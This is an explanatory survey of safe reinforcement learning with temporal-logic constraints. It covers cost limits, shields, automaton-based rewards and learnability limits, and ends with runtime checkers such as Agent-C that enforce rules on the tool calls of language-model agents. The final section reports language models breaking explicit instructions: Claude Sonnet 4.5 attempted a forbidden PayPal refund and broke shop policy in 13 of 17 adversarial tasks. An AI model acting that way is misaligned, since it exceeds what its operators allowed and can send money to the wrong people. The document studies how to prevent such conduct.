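If the program records a cost of 1 for a violation, at most once per run, and costs are not discounted, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. Kalagarla and colleagues use this to put a lower bound on the probability that a signal temporal logic formula holds. Their example is a robot that must reach a place within a set time and then stay there for another set time. The program adds counters to the state that track how much of the formula the robot has satisfied, and records a 1 at the end of the run if the whole formula held. The agent minimises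 a different cost, such as fuel, while keeping the average of this record over runs above a threshold.

A signal that arrives only at the end, or only after a violation, teaches the agent slowly. Quint and colleagues therefore added a cost for getting closer to a violation and a refund for moving away. Their program estimates how many steps usually pass between each automaton state and the next violation, and gives the state a danger value of

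(1/2)^(expected steps to a violation / baseline)

The baseline is the length of a run divided by the cost limit, so a run of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25 has a baseline of 40 steps. A state that is usually 80 steps from a violation has a danger value of 0.25, and one that is 10 steps away has a value of 0.84. Moving from the safer state to the more dangerous one adds a cost proportional to the difference between their values. In the simulated robot tasks, adding this cost increased the return for a given amount of cost only when the penalty weight was small.

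Giving the agent the automaton's state helped more. These tasks used a multiplier and a limit of 25. In two of the hardest, adding the state raised the agent's return from about 2% of an unconstrained agent's return to 20% and 26%. In three others, the agent earned about 3% or less with or without the state. A separate test used fixed penalties to train a simulated running robot not to jerk its joints back and forth. A moderate penalty reduced violations from 83 to 62 per run and raised the reward from 1,555 to 2,524. The largest penalty reduced violations to 17 but also lowered the reward to 639.

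More recent work follows the same plan. *ILCL* (2025) adds automaton states to the CMDP and replaces the yes-or-no cost with one between 0 and 1 derived from the robustness score, so the agent receives a signal before it breaks the formula. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a single limit on a weighted sum of several costs, with fixed weights. In the tank example, the agent could then switch the valve too early more often if it let the tank overflow less often, which separate limits would prevent.

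### Seven forms of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to constrain an agent, one of which is a limit on average total cost. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t, E is the average over runs and P is a probability. The cost can be any number, such as the water level, and each run lasts one day.

| Form | Condition | Requirement it fits |
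|---|---|---|
| average total cost | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d | the valve switches at most 200 times a day on average |
| average time in unsafe states | the same, with a cost of 1 in each unsafe state | the level is above 90 litres for at most ten minutes a day on average |
| chance of an unsafe state | P(the run reaches an unsafe state) ≤ d | the tank overflows on at most one day in 10,000 |
| average cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | the valve is open at 3 a.m. on at most one night in a hundred, and at noon on at most half of all days |
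| total cost in every run | P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1 | the valve never switches more than 200 times in a day |
| cost at every step, fixed limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | the level never exceeds 99 litres |
| cost at every step, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | the level never exceeds 99 litres by day or 80 at night |

A temporal logic formula can fit several of these forms of constraint once the state includes the automaton's memory. If the three-second rule must never be broken, the right form is a fixed limit at every step. If a few early switches a month only add some wear, a limit on average total cost is enough.

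Wachi and colleagues show how to convert a limit on the total into a limit on each step. If the valve may switch 200 times a day and has switched 180 times, 20 switches remain. The total stays within 200 exactly when no step uses more switches than remain. An agent that observes how many switches remain can therefore treat the daily limit as a state-action rule that forbids switching when none remain.

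### What an average hides

Suppose one policy commits ten violations per run in 1% of its runs, and another commits one per run in 10% of its runs. Both average 0.1 violations per run, so a limit on average cost does not distinguish them. But the chance of any violation in a run is 1% for the first policy and 10% for the second.

The average number of violations per run may be the right measure when harm accumulates, as with wear on a valve, but the chance of any violation matters more when the first one does the damage, as when a flood ruins the floor. That chance is never greater than the average, so a designer who wants at most 1% of runs to contain a violation could set the limit on the average at 0.01. This limit would reject a policy that commits ten violations in 1% of runs, even though the policy meets the requirement. Counting only the first violation in each run avoids this problem,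 but the run should then end at that violation, because otherwise the limit would not restrict later ones.

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on six simulated tasks in which at least 95% of runs had to be free of violations. Agents that received a bonus for each safe step kept only 56 to 89% of runs safe. Agents that received the bonus only while the whole run so far had been safe reached 61 to 97%, but their returns were often low. In one task their return was 3, compared with 374 for agents with the step-by-step bonus. As a compromise, other agents received the bonus if the current step and the previous five were all safe. They kept 80 to 88% of runs safe, still below the requirement, and had higher returns than agents with the step-by-step bonus in five of the six tasks.

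An average can also hide how bad the worst runs are. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, known as the conditional value at risk. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot had to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of a run:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
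|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The three Lagrangian methods each add a multiplier to a different learning algorithm. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and FOCOPS instead try to choose each update so that the new policy meets the limit. Of these five algorithms, only CPO met the limit on average, but its robot hardly completed the task. In CPO's worst runs, the cost was still more than five times the limit.

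Tetteh and Fleming then tried several stricter methods, including multipliers that respond to the worst runs and agents that observe their remaining budget. None of them brought the worst 10% within the limit on this task, even when the return fell almost to zero. On two tasks where a robot had to run without speeding, several methods succeeded, including an ordinary multiplier with a lower limit during training. Success seems to depend on the task. Agents often produced runs that were both safe and rewarding in the running tasks, but safe runs among the hazards were rare or earned little.

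### Whether a limit of zero gives a hard constraint

In theory, setting the limit on expected cost to zero makes it a hard constraint. Costs cannot be negative, so the average can be zero only if every run has zero cost.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit on expected cost to zero for ten existing algorithms and trained each agent for 20 million steps on seven simulated tasks. PPO-Lagrangian completed 45 to 86% of runs without a violation, depending on the task. On the four tasks where a robot had to reach a goal or push an object past many hazards, the safest algorithm for each task still had violations in 7 to 16% of runs.

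One reason is that the penalty weight λ can no longer fall, because the program adds η · J_C(π) to it in each round and this amount is never negative. The agent may remain unsafe for a long time if λ starts too low, while a λ that starts too high may make the agent so cautious that it stops doing its task, and λ cannot fall to correct this.

Another reason is that the agent learns only from violations it commits. Suppose the tank overflows one day in 10,000 and each training round simulates 1,000 days. In about 90% of rounds there is no overflow and the measured cost is zero, so the penalty weight stays the same and the agent receives no sign that anything is wrong. A 1,000-day test of the finished policy would usually contain no overflow either.

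The theory is also weaker when the limit is zero. Proofs about these methods often assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, which *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a standard condition. No policy can meet this condition at a limit of zero, because expected cost cannot be negative.

CPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian in all seven tasks, but it earned a negative reward in five of them. When a policy exceeds the limit, CPO updates it only to lower the cost as fast as possible, without regard to the reward. For example, suppose a robot can stay in the hall or enter a kitchen, where it can wash the dishes or touch a hot stove. Early in training it sometimes touches the stove, so the quickest way to lower its cost is to stop entering the kitchen, and it may never learn to wash the dishes safely. Wagner and colleagues' own method requires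 only part of the possible reduction in cost at each update, 75% in the main tests, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. It earned a positive reward in every task, and 66 to 100% of its runs had no violations.

When Wagner and colleagues raised the existing algorithms' limit on expected cost to 15, the agents became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

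### Constraints in ordinary language

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried to let users state constraints in their own words. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* introduces HazardWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent collects objects or reaches goals while obeying an English sentence. Online workers wrote 984 sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some set a limit, such as walking on lava at most five times, and others set a minimum distance from water. A third kind depends on what the agent has already done, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

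In the grid world, one neural network reads the sentence, marks the forbidden squares in the agent's view and estimates how many violations the sentence permits. For rules that depend on history, it also keeps a memory of earlier states. A second network chooses the actions, and a CMDP algorithm trains it with the marked squares as costs. The first network is trained beforehand, because the agent would otherwise learn from wrong costs. Adding the marks from several sentences together imposes them all at once, without retraining.

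When tested on new sentences and new rewards, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as agents trained with other methods and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations. However, Yang and colleagues write that its absolute scores left much room for improvement.

The method also depended on formal constraints. The workers received a precise constraint and put it into words, and the first network learned from the true costs. Each sentence therefore had one correct meaning, which a user's own sentence may not have. A reviewer can inspect the squares the network marks in one situation, but cannot tell from them what it will mark in the next.

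*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes using a program to translate a rule for a language model, such as "Do not reveal private data", into a cost function. That function would then have to detect private data in any text the model writes.

### When to use a cost limit

Constrained training can use any cost that a program can compute at each step, whether from a sensor, a simulator or an automaton. It works with finite and continuous actions and needs no model of the environment. An "eventually" requirement without a deadline cannot serve as such a cost, because its violation cannot be detected at any step of a run.

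The designer should not expect safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee, during or after training, for the best-known algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Algorithms that guarantee safety throughout training usually limit the cost of every step and need more knowledge in advance. According to the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), that knowledge can be a detailed understanding of the environment, such as a control barrier function, or a safe policy to start from. Training on recorded data also avoids accidents, since the agent takes no actions while it learns.

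If a model of the system is available, blocking unsafe actions can be both safer and more useful than penalizing them. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to keep a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor stable with as few control updates as possible. A test predicted whether the next action would tilt the system too far. In one version, a backup controller took over whenever an action failed the test. In another, a failure only added a cost, weighted by a multiplier. The second version had violation rates of up to 35%, and its average interval between updates was 21 to 52% shorter. The backup controller relied on equations that are accurate near the balance point, and many systems have no such equations.

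A designer can also use both methods for different requirements. For the tank, a shield can enforce the level limits and the three-second rule, while a multiplier keeps the valve to an average of 200 switches a day. If the valve exceeds that average by a few switches, it wears out slightly sooner, but the tank does not overflow.

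## Training the agent to satisfy a temporal logic formula

A cost limit cannot enforce a requirement such as "the tank is eventually refilled", but a program can reward the agent for progress towards satisfying a formula that expresses it. Methods based on this idea work with all of LTL, including liveness properties, and need no model of the environment. However, they give no hard guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formula, because the formula is only part of what the agent tries to maximise and does not block actions that violate it.

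### Rewarding progress

An automaton for a safety property needs only an error state that the run must avoid, while one for a liveness property also needs accepting states, which mark progress. An infinite run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

Suppose the tank's owner wants to stop the water from going stale. The level must keep rising above 80 litres (*upper*) and keep falling below 20 (*lower*), but never exceed 99:

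G F *upper* ∧ G F *lower* ∧ G ¬*high*

The automaton has four states: above 80, below 20, in between, and error. The run must visit both of the first two infinitely often.

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, run an automaton of this kind beside the environment and train the agent on the combined state. They call the method logically constrained reinforcement learning. The program keeps a list of the visits that are due. It pays a reward when the agent makes one of them and then crosses that visit off. When the agent makes the last visit on the list, the program starts a new list with all the others. A series of gauge readings might be rewarded like this:

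| Level in litres | Visits due | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | *upper*, *lower* | 0 |
| 82 | *upper*, *lower* | 1 |
| 85 | *lower* | 0 |
| 15 | *lower* | 1 |
| 12 | *upper* | 0 |
| 81 | *upper* | 1 |

An agent that stays above 80 litres earns only one reward. To earn more, it has to keep filling and draining the tank.

At 50 litres, the agent needs to know which visit is due. The state of the four-state automaton here does not always determine the list, since "in between" can follow either visit, although Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that an automaton's state always does. The designer should therefore add the list to the agent's input.

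Some formulas require the agent to guess. F G *up*, for example, means that from some step on, the pendulum stays upright forever, but no automaton can determine from the past whether the pendulum has just come up for the last time. The method therefore gives the agent an extra action with no physical effect, which the agent uses to guess that the pendulum will stay up from now on. If the pendulum falls after that, the guess was wrong and the program discards the run.

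Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many states and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, training converges to a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. If no policy can satisfy the formula, training converges to one that visits as many of the required sets of states as possible. For continuous states, they use neural networks and give no such proof. On the test problems where they could compare it with existing approaches, the method needed about a tenth as many iterations. One of the test problems was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a well-known deep learning agent had failed to score any points.

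The proof depends on a suitable discount factor γ. Suppose the agent can start circulating the water in two ways. A worn valve works immediately with probability 90% and otherwise breaks for good, while a sound valve takes 20 steps longer but always works. With γ = 0.99, a 20-step delay reduces all later rewards to 82% of their value, so the agent chooses the worn valve and satisfies the formula only 90% of the time. With γ = 0.999, the delayed rewards keep 98% of their value and the agent chooses the sound valve. A longer delay would need a γ even closer to 1. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only at steps where the agent receives a reward, so that waiting doesn't reduce the value of later rewards.

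The method also makes satisfying the formula the agent's whole objective, whereas in a CMDP the agent saves energy subject to a limit on violations. A designer who adds a reward for saving energy has to weigh it against the formula, as with a penalty for violations.

### Staying safe during training

An agent trained this way will break the formula many times before it learns to satisfy it. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) adds a second component that restricts exploration. This component needs a rough initial estimate of what the agent's actions do and information about which nearby states are unsafe.

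Before each step, the component estimates how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state within the next few steps. It assumes the agent will act as badly as possible afterwards, whereas the probabilistic shields described earlier assume the agent will act as safely as possible. The component blocks every action whose risk reaches a threshold. In a state the agent has never visited, the component allows only the safest action. As the agent revisits the state and the estimates improve, the component allows more actions and looks fewer steps ahead.

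In one experiment, a robot on a 20-by-20 grid had to reach a target by crossing a narrow bridge between unsafe squares. The grid was slippery, so 15% of moves took the robot to a random neighbouring square or left it where it was. The robot started with a model in which every move succeeded. Without the cautious component, 36.5% of 500 training episodes ended on an unsafe square. Adding the component eliminated these failures and shortened training to 170 episodes. In a version of *Pac-Man* with over 80,000 states, the component reduced the share of failed episodes from 52.7% to 10.8%.

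The grid result is partly due to a well-chosen threshold. The researchers knew how slippery the grid was when they set the threshold at 82%, and they recommend a more conservative setting when the environment is unknown. But a stricter threshold can change what the agent finally learns, for instance by keeping it off a bridge it has to cross. The method reduces accidents during training but does not rule them out, because its early estimates rest on a belief that may be wrong.

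### Rules about things the agent cannot see

Sometimes the agent lacks the sensors that a rule requires. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a separate program with its own sensors and formulas, called a restraining bolt after the devices that restrict droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt runs an automaton for each formula and sends the agent the automata's current states. The agent observes these states but not the features that the formulas refer to, and the bolt gives it an extra reward when the run satisfies a formula.

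The formulas describe finite runs. The designer can write them in LTL for finite runs or in a richer logic that can also express requirements such as "the valve is open only at even-numbered seconds".

One experiment used the game *Breakout*, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. The agent observed the paddle and the ball, but not the bricks. The bolt tracked the bricks and required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could only move the paddle learned to do this in an hour of training. With the same bolt but a slightly different layout, an agent that could also shoot at the bricks learned in five minutes. The researchers chose the time limits so that training always produced a policy that followed the rule. The results therefore show that the agents could learn the rule, but not how reliably they would learn it in a fixed time.

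De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the best policy from its own observations and the states of the automata. The proof assumes that the features hidden from the agent would not help predict what happens next, which is often false. Suppose the restraining bolt uses a camera that the agent cannot see to detect when someone is cleaning the tank, and the formula is G(*cleaning* → ¬*open*). Until the agent breaks this rule, the automaton stays in the same state whether or not anyone is cleaning. The agent therefore cannot learn when to keep the valve shut, only to open it less often. A mask connected to the camera would stop the agent from opening the valve while someone is cleaning.

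The bolt's rewards must also be large enough compared with the agent's ordinary rewards, so the designer has to know roughly how large the ordinary rewards are. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will obey the bolt, even after training, because a designer may attach a formula that the agent cannot satisfy. Checking a finished policy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features. In Varricchione and colleagues' test, the serving robot still broke its rules when it was trained with extra rewards alone.

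### Why finitely many trials are not enough

Hasanbeig and colleagues' proof describes what happens if training never ends. Yang and colleagues studied what an algorithm can guarantee after finitely many trials in an unknown environment, and proved that such a guarantee is possible for finite-horizon LTL formulas and no others.

One guarantee for a learning algorithm is called "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the algorithm is not given them.

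The proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. Each action usually leaves it in g, but with a small probability p it moves the agent to h or q, where it stays forever:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first action | leads to h with probability p | leads to q with probability p |
| second action | leads to q with probability p | leads to h with probability p |

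The formula is F h, "eventually reach h". An agent that knows which environment it is in can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by repeating the right action. But the environments look identical until the agent leaves g for the first time. The probability that this happens at least once in N tries is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.001, the agent has at most a 9.5% chance of discovering the difference in 100 tries. Otherwise it can only guess, so its overall chance of choosing the right action is at most about 55%.

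If the agent knew p, it could choose a sufficient number of tries. To be right with probability 95%, it needs at least 2,302 tries when p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million when p is one in a million. But any fixed number of tries is too few if p is small enough. A simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state does not solve the problem, because the agent still learns about the rare transition only by sampling it.

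The formula G ¬q, "never reach q", has the same difficulty, even though it is a safety property and any visit to q can be detected immediately. The agent still needs the same information to learn which action avoids q. If it picks the wrong action and repeats it forever, it reaches q with probability 1, however small p is.

A finite horizon limits the probability that the wrong action violates the formula. For "do not reach q within 100 steps", that probability is at most 9.5% when p is 0.001, and lower when p is smaller. An event too rare for the agent to notice in training is then also too rare to matter much. Unlike "the tank never overflows", "the tank does not overflow within a year" is therefore learnable in this sense, although it may take an enormous number of trials.

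The theorem does not apply to shields because the designer supplies information about the environment. In a model of environment 1, only the second action can lead to q, so the shield blocks that action even if p is unknown. If the model allowed either action to lead to q, the shield would find no safe action in g and report this before training.

Yang and colleagues tested the theorem by running several existing algorithms while varying p from 0.1 to 0.001. As p decreased, the algorithms needed more samples before they were likely to find a nearly optimal policy. When p is unknown, a designer cannot tell whether training has gone on long enough.

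Yang and colleagues describe several ways round the problem:

- The designer can use a finite-horizon formula. If every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, any formula about a single episode is finite-horizon.
- The designer can supply a lower limit on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, for example, the two environments no longer require an unlimited number of tries.
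- The algorithm can report how far its policy might be from the best one. In the worst case it reports a possible gap of 100%, which says nothing.
- The designer can replace LTL with a similar logic that is less demanding. In geometric LTL, for instance, each "always" or "eventually" covers only a random, finite stretch of time.

Logically constrained reinforcement learning belongs to the last group. Yang and colleagues class it with methods that train on a relaxed version of the formula. The relaxed version matches LTL only as a parameter, such as the discount factor, approaches its limit. For some of these methods, a value short of the limit gives the right policy, but that value depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

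### What formulas and rewards can each express

A designer may need a formula even if the training method turns it into rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including LTL and ordinary discounted rewards, by the rankings of policies they can produce. LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the formula, while discounted rewards rank them by expected return, and each can produce rankings that the other cannot.

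Suppose the tank is full, opening the valve would make it overflow, and the agent opens the valve with probability x at every step. The tank eventually overflows with probability 1 for any x greater than 0, and never overflows if x is 0. Under the formula "the tank never overflows", x = 0 is therefore best and all other values are equally bad. No discounted reward can produce this ranking, because the expected return is a continuous function of x. If all positive values of x gave the same return, x = 0 would have to give that return too. Basing the rewards on the state of an automaton does not help, since the return is still continuous.

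If neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, each policy produces a single run, which either satisfies a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula or does not. The formula therefore cannot rank three policies as best, middle and worst. A reward that penalizes energy use can rank three heating schedules that use 1, 2 and 3 kilowatt-hours a day.

These results only partly apply to constraints. A constraint only needs to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, so it does not matter that LTL cannot rank three policies. The weakness of discounted rewards also disappears if the limit on expected cost is zero, because only x = 0 meets that limit. With any positive limit, the weakness returns. Late overflows add little to the discounted total, so a policy with a small enough positive x meets the limit even though the tank is certain to overflow eventually.

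Many constraints set a threshold, such as "satisfy the formula with probability at least 95%", and treat all policies above it as equally acceptable. The paper proves that no method of scoring individual runs and averaging the scores can express every such ranking of policies. An LTL formula scores each run 0 or 1, so it cannot express these rankings alone. The designer has to state the threshold separately, as with the limit in a CMDP.

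The paper also cites a proof by Abel and colleagues that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be captured by any ordinary reward function. Suppose each day is hot or cold with equal probability, and the designer accepts only policies that refill the tank early on exactly one of the two kinds of day. A policy's average reward is the sum of a hot-day part and a cold-day part, so the average rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, "always early" and "never early". If both acceptable policies reach a required minimum, at least one unacceptable policy must reach it too. Two reward functions, each with its own minimum, solve this example, since one can exclude "always early" and the other "never early". But according to the paper, Miura showed that even several such reward functions cannot capture every set.

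The comparison is also limited to policies that depend only on the current state. Most temporal formulas require policies with memory, and many but not all of the results extend to such policies.

### Replacing the automaton with a learned predictor

An automaton can be too large to build, and for some requirements no finite automaton exists. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a trained neural network that predicts from the run so far whether the agent will satisfy the requirement. A second network chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, which are a learned summary of the past.

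To train the predictor, a program only has to label each finished run as satisfying the requirement or not. It does not have to identify which steps brought the agent closer to success. The action network learns from a reward for each time the agent satisfies the requirement, and an exponential weighting makes rare successful runs count for more.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to visit two landmarks repeatedly, visit a third whenever it had visited a fourth, and avoid a forbidden area and another robot. Brozovich and colleagues report an average reward of 0.091 for their new method, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that received the automaton's state. The second-place method's results varied enough between training runs that part of the difference may be due to chance. The new method learned more slowly than the others. These rewards do not show how often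 the robot entered the forbidden area.

A second test used a requirement that no finite automaton can track, because it needs a counter with no upper limit. On a small grid, the agent had to complete one errand any number of times and then a second errand the same number of times. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to complete each errand nine times. In the fifth, it never completed each more than once. A method whose automaton counted only to 15, which already took 137 states, completed each errand twice.

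This success depended on the predictor's network type and the exponential weighting. With two other common types of network, the average count stayed below 1. Without the weighting, the agent completed each errand only once.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that the predictor's features can fully replace the automaton's state under certain assumptions. One is that some automaton can describe the requirement, which counts as satisfied once that automaton reaches an accepting state. Another is that, in any given situation, the chances of success from different automaton states differ by more than 4ε, where ε is the predictor's maximum error. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, 137 states can be this far apart only if the predictor is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. With an unlimited counter there would be infinitely many states, and no accuracy would be enough. The assumption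 about chances of success also fails early in training, when the agent almost never succeeds and the chances are all close to zero.

The experiments are more encouraging than these conditions suggest. A simple classifier could recover the true automaton state from the predictor's features with over 99% accuracy in the robot tasks and 94% in the counting task. But the designer can no longer inspect the memory. A reviewer can check each state of the automaton for the three-second rule, but would get no warning if the predictor's features stopped tracking the time since the last switch.

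### Building formulas into sequence models

Some agents, such as Decision Transformers and Trajectory Transformers, learn entirely from recorded runs. They learn to predict what comes next in a sequence of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because they imitate the recordings and aim for high rewards, they may also reproduce violations that the recordings contain.

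Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a formula to the training objective. The model learns by minimising

α · L_φ + (1 − α) · L_D

where L_D measures how badly the model predicts the recorded runs and L_φ measures how far the runs it generates are from satisfying the formula φ. There are too many possible runs to check them all, so a program estimates L_φ from samples. It uses a smooth version of the automaton, which lets the training algorithm calculate how a small change in the model would affect the result.

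In a simulated navigation environment, agents trained this way satisfied their formulas more often than ordinary sequence models and earned similar rewards. The formulas included "eventually reach the goal and never enter a hazard". Each episode is finite, so "eventually" means before the episode ends.

The weight α is difficult to set for the same reason as a penalty weight. If α is too small, the formula has little effect on the model, and if it is too large, the model can satisfy the formula by generating runs that would never happen in the real environment. A Trajectory Transformer predicts the next states as well as the actions, so it might learn to predict that the tank stays below 99 litres even with the valve open.

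Ansarifard and colleagues point out that their method, unlike a shield, needs no model of the environment and accepts any LTL formula over finite runs. However, the formula affects the agent only during training. Nothing checks its actions afterwards, so it can still break the formula, especially in situations missing from the recordings. The researchers leave for future work a version that also restricts the agent's choices while it generates actions.

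## Constraining the tool calls of language model agents

Some systems already restrict a language model agent's choices while it generates actions. These agents act by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a database, send an email or issue a refund. The model writes each call as text, giving the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number. According to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process in which each tool call is an action, although the agent often observes only part of the state.

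The simplest safeguard is a list of forbidden tools, which works for tools the agent never needs. Suppose, though, that an online shop's agent can look up customers, read orders and issue refunds. It should issue a refund only after identifying the customer as the owner of the order, but the refund call is the same before and after that check, down to the order number. Forbidding the refund tool would prevent the agent from doing its job, while leaving it off the list could let the agent send money to a stranger. The shop needs a rule that allows or forbids the call based on what the agent has already done.

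Writing a rule into a model's instructions does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a case where a customer had paid by credit card and insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund, although its instructions explicitly prohibited it.

### The rule language of Agent-C

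Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against formal rules before the call takes effect. Its language has five basic conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | whenever the agent calls tool A, it has already called tool B |
| After | whenever the agent calls tool A, it calls tool B at some later point |
| Seq | the agent calls tool A and later tool B |
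| Forall | every call to tool A meets a condition |
| Exists | at least one call to tool A meets a condition |

The designer can join these with "and", "or" and "not". The conditions can also compare the arguments of two calls, use the results of earlier calls, and read values from the tools' own data, such as the owner of an order. In slightly simplified notation, the identification rule for refunds is

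Before(refund(order), true, f: find_customer(email), output(f) = state(owner(order)))

Here "true" means the rule applies to every refund. The last part requires that the order belong to the customer the agent identified, so identifying one customer does not permit a refund on another customer's order.

A second rule covers where refunds go. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula checks that the payment method matches the order or that its identifier contains "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so it is weaker than the policy unless the refund tool checks this itself. The policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode, so a complete identification rule must include this as a second option joined by "or".

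Because the language has no "next" operator, a designer can require a confirmation email at some point after each refund, but not as the very next call. The water tank's three-second rule would need a timer among the values available to the rules.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

When the developer has access to the model's probabilities for each token, the small units in which it writes text, Agent-C works as follows:

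1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time, while a program checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Once the call is complete, the program reads any state values that the rules mention.
3. A solver searches for a continuation of the run that includes this call and satisfies all the rules.
4. If there is none, the program deletes the call and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.

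After a set number of failures, the program records an error message that the model can read before its next attempt. Companies that offer models over the internet usually do not reveal all the token probabilities, so for these models the program has to discard the whole response and ask again. Kamath and colleagues compared both versions on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The version that uses token probabilities completed 42% of the shop tasks and generated 40% fewer tokens than the version that discards whole responses, which completed 37%.

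The solver checks whether the run can still satisfy the constraints, which is weaker than checking whether the agent can guarantee that it will. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund and forbids emails to unverified addresses. If the agent issues the refund before verifying the address, the solver accepts the call because the verification might succeed later. If the verification keeps failing, the agent can never send the required email. A shield computed like the one for the tank would treat the result of the verification as an opponent's move, so it would make the agent verify the address before issuing the refund.

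When the agent tries to finish, the solver checks whether the run may end. If a required call is still missing, the run ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules, assuming no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

### Compliance and task success

The main test was τ-bench, a set of 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, in which a second language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of runs. In the table, a task counts as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

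| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Task success, without Agent-C | Task success, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

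Perfect compliance was expected from the proof, so task success is the more informative result. It roughly doubled for the open model, which suggests that the agent often found a permitted way to do the task after the program rejected a forbidden one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, violations fell from 30% of runs to none, but task success rose by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the runs that would have broken a rule apparently ended without completing the task.

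Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for each business in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of the 17 shop tasks and did what the customer wanted in five. With Agent-C, it did neither in any task. The checks increased the average time per task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### What other rule languages can mention

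In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues use rules that mention only a tool's name and arguments, for example that the agent may send chat messages only to "alice". Because such rules cannot refer to earlier events, a language model proposes new ones after each tool result. If a solver finds that the new rules allow no calls that the old ones forbade, they take effect immediately. Otherwise they need approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In the shop, the refund tool would be forbidden at first, and the model would propose allowing it once the agent had identified the customer. This can work, but no written rule requires identification first, so a reviewer cannot check that requirement in advance.

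Each rule in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has a trigger, a small program that checks the current situation, and a response that the designer chooses. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the response can be to ask the user to confirm. The designer can also choose to stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider. The rules in *Tether* (2026) similarly match a type of action and test the current state, and the designer sets a default for calls that no rule covers.

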